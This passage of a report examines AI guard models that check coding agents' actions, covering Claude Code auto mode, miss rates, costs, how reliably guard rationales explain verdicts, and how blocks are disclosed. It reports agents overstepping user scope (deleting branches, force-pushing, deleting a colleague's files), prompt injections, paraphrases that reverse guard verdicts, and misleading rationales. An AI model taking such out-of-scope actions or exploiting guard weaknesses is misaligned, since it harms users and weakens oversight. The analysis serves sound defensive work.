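| One-token verdict, then reasoning on 8.5% of actions | 0.5 s on average | 51 s |

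The input to each check also grows, because the guard needs the session history to judge whether the user asked for an action. If the policy and request take 3,000 tokens and each action adds 200, the guard reads 3,200 tokens for the first check and 23,000 for the last, or 1.31 million over the session. With a cache that lasts between calls, only 23,000 of those tokens are new.

### How Claude Code decides what to check

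Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts and paid less attention to them over time. Some users turned the prompts off. The company's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared copy of the code.

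Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with a cascade that starts with fixed rules:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without a model's verdict. So do actions the user has approved in advance, unless the approval is broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
- Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them later through version control.
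- Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and most other actions go to the guard.

The guard first answers with a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the guard reads the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Nearly all of the prompt is already in the cache, so most of the second pass's latency and cost comes from generating the reasoning.

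The guard sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the guard to approve something it shouldn't, and the tools' results, which may contain prompt injections (instructions planted in a file or web page to take control of the agent). In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the guard worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving out the results also saves tokens. If each result added 2,000 tokens to the session above, the uncached total would rise from 1.31 million to 11.2 million.

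### What the second pass gains and loses

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. Anthropic tested the guard on 52 real overeager actions, ordinary traffic, and invented attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| Test set | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
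| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass reviews only actions that the first pass flagged, so it can remove blocks but not add them. It cleared about 95 per cent of the harmless actions it reviewed and about 11 per cent of the overeager ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then try a force-push, which overwrites the existing history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. The second pass is supposed to find legitimate reasons for alarming actions, so unsurprisingly it sometimes accepts a bad one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix that did more good than harm.

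The 17 per cent miss rate represents nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The miss rate certainly rose from 6.6 per cent, but the size of the increase is uncertain because it is based on five or six actions.

The sample also includes only cases where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the guard may be worse at recognising those too.

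### Small error rates over a long session

The chance of a false block, like that of a slow call, grows with the number of actions checked in a session. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session of 100 checked actions is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent.

| Checked actions | First pass alone (8.5%) | Both passes (0.4%) |
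|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 8% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 33% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

If every false block ended the session, about a third of the 100-action sessions would stop needlessly. Auto mode instead gives the agent the denial and its reason as the tool's result, and tells it to find a safer way without working around the block. The agent keeps everything it has done so far and usually needs only one retry after a false block, whereas a chat user has to do the retrying themselves after a wrongful refusal.

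OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar guard. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where they needed no review. The guard reviewed the other 720, which would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

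Retries also give the guard more chances to miss a dangerous action. If it missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions, each independently, an agent that attempted three would have a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Auto mode therefore returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Random false blocks would seldom trigger either limit. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, reaching 20 would take 5,000 checked actions on average. According to Anthropic's current documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the guard lacks information about the user's infrastructure. More retries won't fix that, but an administrator can add the company's trusted services to the settings.

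Actual sessions vary too much for this calculation to predict them well. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. False blocks alone would produce that figure if each session had 26 checked actions, but some of the denials were presumably correct.

Errors add up across rules as well as actions. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested the decision model Jev on 23 rules at once. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, Jev raised false alarms on only 2.5 per cent of the rule checks that should have been negative, but it interrupted 30.6 per cent of harmless actions. If the errors had been independent, it would have interrupted about 44 per cent, so several rules probably tended to trigger false alarms on the same action.

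Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover cut the interruptions to 4.8 per cent and raised the share of hazards caught from 89.3 to 98.2 per cent. At a median of 120 ms per request and $0.46 per thousand requests, checking 100 actions would take about 12 seconds and cost about 5 cents. Beno's company sells an approval tool for agents. The test actions were synthetic, and some harmless ones were designed to look dangerous, so ordinary work should cause fewer interruptions.

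### The delay over a whole task

A small guard model can reason about every action without delaying the agent much. StepGuard, released in August 2026, has 4 billion parameters and writes a few sentences of analysis before each verdict. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the guard's delay on AgentDojo, a test where agents handle tasks such as email and banking while planted instructions try to divert them. Each check took about 600 ms and 196 tokens. With 4.22 checks per task, the guard added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24 per cent of the total task time.

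That percentage would be higher for a faster agent. The AgentDojo tasks lasted about 35 seconds, so the agent and its tools spent nearly 8 seconds on each checked action. In the running example, the main model takes about 2.6 seconds to write a 100-token tool call. If the tool responds instantly, a 600 ms check makes that step 23 per cent longer.

A guard that blocks too often can also lengthen the task by causing retries. ShieldAgent, another guard in the test, took 896 ms per check and made 5.86 checks per task, which took up 12.04 per cent of the task time. It flags many more harmless actions than StepGuard, which probably explains at least some of the extra checks. Operators should therefore time whole tasks as well as single checks.

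StepGuard cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 25.1 to 1.2 per cent, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. But on AgentHarm, which tests agents with explicitly harmful requests and harmless counterparts, the completion rate for the harmless tasks fell by about a quarter, from 70.9 to 52.8 per cent. Zheng and colleagues found that 44 per cent of StepGuard's false alarms on their other test sets were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

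### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

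The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's refusal rate stayed flat. They refused only six commands that the guard allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and the set-up probably favoured the guard. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes depend on what the user meant. Still, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that approving commands out of habit is a weak safeguard, but it provides little evidence about careful review of a few important commands by an engineer. Anthropic still recommends personal review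 for high-stakes changes to production systems.

The company's other evidence is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the modes themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09 per cent without auto mode, so the main models accounted for most of the resistance.

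### Who gets the check and who pays for it

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, said only that the check might have a "small impact" on tokens, cost and delay. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the tokens the check uses. A week later, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on those plans.

In current versions, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, although organisations can choose a different default. Runs with no user present start in manual mode unless someone selects another mode.

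Anthropic still counts guard calls towards token usage for Enterprise plans, direct API accounts and customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. However, there are no separate calls to bill when Anthropic's server reviews the actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it.

A paying account's bill depends mainly on how many shell commands and network operations the agent runs. At Sonnet 5.5's list price of $2 per million input tokens, the 1.31 million tokens in the earlier session would cost $2.62 before any caching discount. This is only a rough estimate because Anthropic's guard normally runs on Sonnet 5.

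### When the user leaves the limits unstated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found a far higher miss rate than the 17 per cent Anthropic reported. On tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope wasn't, auto mode missed 81 per cent of out-of-scope actions. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the guard never reads. Of the out-of-scope actions it did read, it missed 70.3 per cent. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to their deliberately ambiguous tasks.

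*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks to examine why checks miss so much. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's files. The benchmark counts this as out of scope, although the user never said whose files to delete. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result.

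The researchers then added one sentence stating the permitted scope and asked each product's guard to judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

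Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The exact rates are uncertain, especially for Claude Code, which had only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its guard missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs on the original requests.

A stronger guard model didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to give any second-pass verdicts and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

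Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the extra sentence, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94 per cent of its runs, up from 25 per cent. The sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct, but users will often forget a limit or describe it badly.

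Some limits are also hard to enforce from the command alone. A command to cancel a numbered job, for example, doesn't show who owns it. In a test of several models with the scope stated, guards missed 60 per cent of out-of-scope job cancellations when they weren't given earlier tool results and 4 per cent when they were. Giving the guard every result would expose it to planted instructions, so supplying selected facts is a sensible compromise. Claude Code, for instance, looks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it and gives the guard what it finds.

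Users can also state limits during a session. If someone writes "don't push", Claude Code's guard treats that as a reason to block any push, even one that the default rules allow. But the guard rereads the conversation for each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation. A fixed deny rule in the settings doesn't depend on the conversation, so it is safer for a limit that must always apply.

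## What can no longer be explained when a model decides

When a fixed deny rule blocks an action, anyone can look up the condition that the action met. A guard model that blocks the same action usually leaves only a score and perhaps a category, and even its developers may not know how the model produced them.

### Two records of one block

Suppose two services wrongly block the crime novelist who asked for a more frightening blackmail note. One uses a word list and logs "rule 14, threats, matched: kill". The other uses a guard model and logs "violence, 0.83, threshold 0.7". The novelist, or the employee who handles the complaint, may have four questions.

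| Check | Which policy applied? | Which text triggered it? | Why does that text count? | What change would have avoided the block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | The rule's number and name | The exact match | Unknown, unless someone recorded a reason for the rule | Removing every match |
| Guard that returns a score | A category at most | Unknown | Unknown | Found only by trial |
| Classifier that marks words | A category at most | The marked words, approximately | Unknown | Found only by trial |
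| Reasoning guard | The clause it names | The words it quotes | The reason it gives, which may not be the real one | A guess that needs a trial |

The word list's record identifies the word but doesn't explain why it should count as a threat in a fictional note. Any further explanation is available only if the person who put "kill" on the list wrote down why.

A person who sees only the category under which a classifier flagged a text cannot tell whether the classifier applied that category correctly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues through OpenAI's free moderation classifier. Violence accounted for 81.5 per cent of the content it flagged. The flagged content included a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and descriptions of television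 police dramas. OpenAI's description of the violence category permits neutral depictions of violence in context, so the classifier probably misapplied the label in these cases.

Some guards, such as streaming guards and probes, score every token, so their logs can show where the score crossed the threshold. But each score depends on all the earlier text, so the words responsible may be several sentences back.

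Staff can look for those words by removing each word in turn and running the guard again. The novelist's request has 19 words, so this takes 19 more guard calls, which would cost about half a cent with the hosted reasoning guard priced earlier. If the score falls below 0.7 only when "kill" is missing, that word was necessary for the block. The method fails when either of two words is enough on its own, because removing one leaves the other. Testing every pair as well takes another 171 calls, and a 2,000-token conversation has far too many combinations to test.

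### Why similar texts get different verdicts

Training produces the conditions that a guard model applies by adjusting billions of weights until the verdicts fit the labelled examples, and nobody writes those conditions down. The 8-billion-parameter guard in the latency estimate performs about 48 trillion operations to check one request. An operator could in principle record them all, but the record would not explain the verdict, because no single operation corresponds to a clause of the policy.

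Giving the guard model a written policy makes the policy visible, but not how the model interprets it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, calls this a structural vulnerability. The model has to interpret the definitions and category boundaries in each case.

Harmless rewording can change a guard model's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example in which a guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 (safe) but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41 (unsafe). They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma on sets of paraphrased answers, and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict on the original.

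| Guard's score for the original answer | Originals with at least one reversed verdict |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe, 0.75 or above | 0.06–0.8% |
| Ambiguous | 24–83% |
| Confidently unsafe, 0.25 or below | 36–75% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a guard that had rated an answer unsafe with high confidence often passed a reworded version. But the rates are rough. Several are round numbers such as 50 and 75 per cent, which suggests that few answers fell into this group. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

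Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores, which reduced the average reversal rate by 45 to 81 per cent. They conclude that the training also helps with unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, but their results are mixed. In those styles, Llama Guard 3 reversed fewer confidently unsafe verdicts after training, but its reversal rate for confidently safe verdicts rose from 6.5 to 10 per cent.

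A verdict can also depend on chance in training. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times and changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. On 34.2 per cent of the test texts, at least two versions disagreed. For 16 versions of a second classifier, the figure was 23.9 per cent.

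These percentages grow with the number of versions compared, so they overstate the risk to a single user. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on 8.3 per cent of texts, so that share would have received the opposite verdict if the operator had deployed a different version. The rate should be much lower in ordinary traffic, because several of the test sets were built to be difficult and the published model was right on only 58 to 83 per cent of their texts. But versions sometimes disagreed even where human annotators were unanimous.

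Gomez and colleagues argue that limits on speech should follow rules, and compare such a classifier to a judge who flips a coin. That overstates the arbitrariness, because on a typical disputed text about 86 per cent of the versions gave the same answer. Their stronger point is that people can detect this arbitrariness only by comparing several models, not by examining the deployed model alone. Sending the 4,090 requests blocked each day in the threshold example to a second guard would cost about $1 a day, and staff could first review the blocks on which the two guards disagree.

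Different products disagree more than retrained copies of one product. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) ran a set of moderation classifiers on comments connected with three US news networks. Their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They unanimously flagged just 0.03 per cent of the comments. Some of this disagreement is due to different definitions of "offensive" rather than to error.

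Newer general models seem to agree far more often. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) finds that the decisions of Gemma 4, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 are highly consistent on moderated posts, but the categories they assign are less so. Of the posts that Gemma labelled as intolerance or a threat, Gemini labelled many "rude" and a few safe. Two services could therefore block the same message and give its author different reasons.

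### When the model changes

A service that replaces its guard may treat the same request differently the next day. Dai and colleagues repeated their tests through the summer of 2025 and found that OpenAI's moderation classifier gave constant results between public updates, so a dedicated guard can be stable. The refusal rates of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's models all changed, and the companies did not announce changes for particular topics. In the second half of August, for example, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more articles related to Israel.

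Dedicated classifiers can drift too. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that scores from Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, varied enough over time to change the ranking of the models evaluated with it.

Experiments outside moderation show how much a new model version can change verdicts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models graded essays, and each of five version updates changed how strict the grading was. Some updates made it stricter and others more lenient, even within one family of models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review research papers. The share of papers they would accept differed by 43 to 79 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, while changing the prompt or the software around a model changed its share by at most 25 points. The Opus comparison used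 a small sample of papers. A guard would probably change less between versions, because reviewing depends more on taste than most safety decisions do.

Adjusting the threshold corrects only some of these changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a model's score as

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *z* lists the model's assessments on several criteria, *w* gives the weight of each criterion, *b* is a constant and *g* is a function that always rises. If only *b* changes, every score moves in the same direction and a new threshold restores the old verdicts. If *w* changes, the order of the texts can change too.

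Suppose one message scores 0.9 as a threat and 0.1 as an insult, and another scores the reverse. With equal weights, both get 0.5 before *g* is applied. If the new version weights threats at 0.8 and insults at 0.2, the first message gets 0.74 and the second 0.26. No adjustment to the old 0.5 can produce both results. The calibration formula in the section on thresholds has the same limit, because it keeps all texts in their original order.

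An operator who hosts an open-weight guard model can at least keep the old weights and repeat a disputed check months later. Customers of a hosted guard model can repeat the check only while the provider keeps that version available.

### Whether a rationale gives the real reason

A reasoning guard writes a rationale that looks like a full explanation. When it blocks the novelist's request, the rationale might read, "The user wants a threatening message. The policy forbids threats." The employee could conclude that the guard overlooked the exemption for fiction, and then rewrite the exemption. Rewriting it would help only if the rationale describes what actually led to the block.

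Researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a human reader, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's internal reasoning (*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, 2026). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and fluent writing makes the difference hard to notice.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat articles. GPT-4.1 refused 166 times in the first run and cited the length of the text as a reason in 103 of those refusals. The researchers later cut such articles to 19,000 characters, about the median length in their collection, and asked again. Some requests then succeeded, but the models refused others and still cited length, although they had repeated many longer articles. Length can't be the whole reason in those cases. These were refusals by main models, but a guard that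 writes its reasons in the same way could also give reasons that don't fully explain its decisions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It found that models' explanations of their own answers help other models predict their behaviour, so the explanations contain real information. But about 7 per cent of the explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, meaning that every model that used them made the wrong prediction. For two very small open-weight models, the rate was about 15 per cent. If 7 per cent of a guard's rationales were equally misleading, staff who investigated the 4,090 daily blocks would be misled nearly 300 times a day. This figure is only an illustration, because the study did not test guards.

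A guard model's verdict may contradict its rationale. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that guards sometimes answered "safe" even though the rationale identified a harmful request, which causes a miss. They also found false blocks, where the guard answered "unsafe" even though the rationale described a harmless request.

To measure the problem, they had evaluator models score whether each rationale applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it:

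consistency = λ × policy score + (1 − λ) × verdict score,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 8.02 on requests, apparently out of 10. After training on selected rationales and adjusting the internal connection between reasoning and verdict, it averaged 9.39. Its F1 score, at 81.6, was less than a point above GuardReasoner's.

Consistency and accuracy don't always improve together, so a guard can produce more convincing records while making slightly worse decisions. In a separate comparison, a standard training method based on preferred answers scored 9.65 for consistency on requests, against 9.36 for ConsisGuard, but its F1 was about a point lower.

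A high consistency score also doesn't show that the reasoning caused the verdict. To create the training examples, Wang and colleagues gave a larger model the request, the policy and the correct verdict, and asked for a rationale. The guard therefore learned from rationales written to justify a verdict that had already been supplied. Their second training step is meant to tie the verdict more closely to the reasoning, and the internal measurements suggest that it does. But they did not test whether changing the written rationale would change the verdict.

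OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including descriptions that don't match the operator's policy. OpenAI avoided training the reasoning to look a certain way, since that could make it less informative about how the model reaches its verdicts.

Rationales are still useful for finding errors. If a rationale contradicts its verdict, at least one of them is wrong, and software can flag such cases for a person to review. Staff should also test any claim in a rationale that can be tested. For example, they could state more clearly that the blackmail note is part of a novel and run the guard again. If the guard still blocks the request, missing the fictional context was probably not the real cause.

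### Three ways to make explanations cheaper

Three guards avoid making every user wait for a written explanation. Protect gives its verdict first and writes the rationale afterwards. LEG marks words instead of writing sentences. LR-Guard, released in October 2026, reconstructs its reasoning only when somebody asks.

| Guard | Time to the verdict | Time with the explanation | Test of the explanation |
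|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 65 ms | 653 ms | No faithfulness test reported |
| LEG | 8–15 ms | No extra time | Masking the marked words |
| LR-Guard | 505 ms, including key phrases | 2,800 ms | Comparison with another model's reasoning |

*Protect* describes the simplest of the three designs. The service acts on the label as soon as it arrives, and the rationale goes to a log or to the user about 0.6 seconds later. Since the guard writes the label first, the rationale is a justification written afterwards and can't have contributed to the decision, though it may draw on the same internal information.

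The guard learned to write these justifications from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on them may also improve the verdicts. On text about sexism, the version that gave its justification after the verdict had an F1 of 95.0 on violations, compared with 92.7 for a version trained only on labels and 89.9 for one that reasoned before the verdict. On toxicity and prompt injection, the version trained only on labels did best.

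LEG's training labels also came from a language model. Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one of the two questions always contained a false assumption. They used its word labels only when it rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one. After training on AEGIS 2.0, the largest LEG model matched the word labels in that data set's test set with an F1 of 79.6, compared with 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME, two general explanation methods.

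That comparison provides little evidence about faithfulness. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each word affected a particular classifier, but the test scored them on agreement with GPT-4o-mini. If a classifier had blocked a prompt because of an irrelevant word, a method that correctly identified that word would have lost points.

LEG's masking test is better evidence. Islam and Surdeanu hid the words that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe and ran the classifier again. The table gives the F1 score of the largest LEG model, trained and tested on the same data set.

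| Words masked | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| One | 66.1 | 83.9 |
| Two | 50.3 | 80.2 |
| Three | 37.8 | 77.7 |

On AEGIS 2.0, the three marked words in each prompt account for much of the classifier's ability to recognise unsafe prompts. On WildGuardMix, the classifier still recognised most unsafe prompts with those words masked, so they were only part of the reason for its decisions, perhaps because prompts in that dataset contain more than three harmful words. The results don't include a comparison with masking other words at random, which would show how much of the drop in recognition comes from damaging the sentence.

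Masking tests only one aspect of faithfulness. If *s* is the guard's score for the full text, researchers often measure

- comprehensiveness = *s* − score without the marked words, which should be high
- sufficiency = *s* − score for the marked words alone, which should be low.

Suppose the novelist's request scores 0.83, the request without "kill" scores 0.10, and "kill" alone scores 0.40. Comprehensiveness is 0.73, so the word mattered a lot. Sufficiency is 0.43, so the word alone doesn't explain the verdict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such tests can favor opposite explanations of the same output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. LEG's test resembles the comprehensiveness measure, so it isn't enough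 on its own to show that an explanation is faithful.

LR-Guard, the latent version of ARBITER mentioned earlier, replaces ARBITER's written arguments with 32 special tokens, which it processes in one pass. If somebody requests an explanation, a separate component trained together with the guard turns the stored results into text. ARBITER took 9.8 seconds for a single prompt on an H100. The 664 ms quoted earlier is its time per prompt in batches of 50.

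Reconstructing an explanation in batches of 50 adds 84 ms of processor time per request. Explaining all of the day's million requests would therefore take about 23 processor-hours, while explaining only the 4,090 blocked requests would take less than six minutes.

An operator needs to know why LR-Guard blocked a request, but the reconstructed text may not give the real reason. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* scores the text on its similarity to ARBITER's, with results from 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 would mean that both texts have the same direction in the comparison model's representation. High similarity shows that LR-Guard can imitate another model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the text explains LR-Guard's own decision.

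One person also checked 100 examples and found all three parts of ARBITER's reasoning preserved in 72. The reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85. In the other 15, an employee would have read an explanation that didn't support the decision, though some of these may be cases where ARBITER and LR-Guard disagreed about the prompt.

To test the special tokens directly, the researchers replaced their internal values with values from another prompt. Values from a prompt with the opposite label generally made LR-Guard less confident in the correct verdict, and values from one with the same label made it more confident on average. The tokens therefore influence the verdict, but the experiment did not test whether the reconstructed sentences describe that influence accurately.

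Of the three, LEG has the best evidence that its explanation is connected to the verdict, though it can only highlight words. Protect and LR-Guard produce text that is easier to read, and an operator should label that text as a possible reason for the verdict.

### What written rules fail to explain

Real filters often contain thousands of patterns, so it would be unfair to compare a model's hidden weights with one clear rule. The combined effect of the patterns may be hard to explain, even though each match is easy to explain. If rule 14 blocks "kill", rule 212 allows "kill" before "process", and rule 640 blocks any threat that names a person, nobody can predict the result for a new sentence without running the filter. With 1,000 rules, there are nearly 500,000 pairs that might conflict.

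A list of patterns is also a poor statement of what the operator wants. The policy for the novelist is "Allow threats between characters in fiction", which a word list can only approximate with signs such as "novel" or "chapter". A model that reads the policy may apply it imperfectly, but the novelist can read it too and object if a verdict plainly contradicts it.

Exact rules become easier to evade once the operator discloses them, because anyone who has them can work out what the filter will miss. Operators therefore often keep their rules secret, so the public doesn't benefit from staff being able to read them. Publishing a policy written in ordinary language is less risky because it describes the forbidden purpose, not the exact words that trigger a block.

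This is a good argument for model judgement, but it depends on how well the model follows the policy. In OpenAI's test with several policies at once, the company's internal Safety Reasoner did better than gpt-oss-safeguard but got every label right on only 52.2 per cent of examples. The test was deliberately difficult, but a published policy is a reliable guide to a guard's behaviour only if the operator also measures how often the guard departs from it.

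For a chat service, a short policy with a few dozen examples and their verdicts would probably be clearer to users than thousands of patterns. The examples should include close pairs, such as a threat in a novel and the same threat addressed to a neighbour. Staff can run them through every new version of the guard and see which verdicts have changed. This doesn't explain an individual score, but it makes the guard's behaviour easier to predict without relying on explanations the guard generates.

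### Checking answers with formal logic

Amazon takes another approach with Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Bedrock Guardrails that it made generally available in August 2025. The operator supplies a document, such as a refund policy, and a language model converts it into logical rules for the operator to review. When the main model answers a customer, a language model translates the question and answer into the terms of those rules. A solver, a program that applies formal logic, then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely compatible with them.

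Suppose the policy is

refund allowed → returned within 30 days and unopened.

A customer returns an unopened kettle after 35 days, and the main model promises a refund. The solver finds a contradiction and identifies the rule that the promise breaks. It can also prove that there would be no contradiction if the customer had returned the kettle within 30 days. In this case, the solver answers all four questions in the first table, as long as the translation is correct.

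The translation into formal logic is the weak point, because a language model still does it. If that model translates "five weeks" as 25 days, the solver will reach the wrong conclusion even though its reasoning is valid. AWS advertised verification accuracy of up to 99 per cent. Even at that rate, a service that checked a million answers a day would get about 10,000 wrong results. Staff can inspect the translated values to find the error, which they can't do when the check returns only a score.

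The method suits policies with definite conditions, such as dates, amounts and eligibility. It helps the novelist much less. An operator could write the rule "threat and not fiction → block", but a language model would still have to decide whether the note is a threat and whether it is fiction, and nobody can fully explain those decisions.

Amazon's feature also has practical limits. At launch it worked only in English and could not check an answer while it streamed, so a service had to hold back the whole answer to check it before users saw it. The feature reports its findings to the application, whose developers have to decide how to handle them. AWS recommends using it with content filters, because it doesn't protect against prompt injection.

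## Telling users about a block and keeping a record

When a guard model blocks a request, the service has to decide how much to tell the user, even if nobody can fully explain the block. A novelist whose harmless request was blocked by mistake gets the same notice as someone testing what the filter lets through.

### Five responses to a block

| Response | What an honest user learns | What someone probing the filter learns |
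|---|---|---|
| Refuse without a reason | The service won't answer | The guard blocked this wording |
| Refuse with a category | Which topic caused the block | Which classifier blocked it |
| Fall back visibly | A less capable model gave the answer | The guard blocked this wording, and how the other model answers it |
| Fall back silently | Nothing, and may think the main model is poor | Nothing directly, though a change in speed or style can give the switch away |
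| Ask the user to wait for a longer check | The system has doubts about the request | A first check flagged the request, and later the final verdict |

In the threshold example, the guard blocks 4,090 requests a day, of which 4,000 are harmless. A silent fallback would mislead the senders of those 4,000 requests to keep information from the senders of the other 90, most of whom are probably not studying the filter. That is hard to justify unless a single successful probe could do enormous damage.

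Naming the category that triggered a block helps honest users much more than attackers, because someone who asks for malware can already guess which classifier blocked the request. A pharmacist who sees "biology" knows that the topic caused the block and can rephrase the question or apply for verified access. Without the category, the pharmacist might mistake the refusal for a technical fault. The service should not reveal the score or the threshold, since they would show someone testing the classifier how close each attempt came to getting through.

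Fallback suits requests that are risky only when a very capable model answers them. If the answer would be dangerous from any model, the service should refuse. Fallback also needs spare capacity on the second model, because Anthropic's API returns the original refusal when that model is overloaded. An operator who expects 4,090 fallbacks a day therefore has to reserve enough capacity for the busiest hour.

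### The restriction that Fable 5 users could not see

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's apps told users whenever a request about cybersecurity or biology fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card passage on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, with no sign to the user, by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations or adding a small set of retrained weights.

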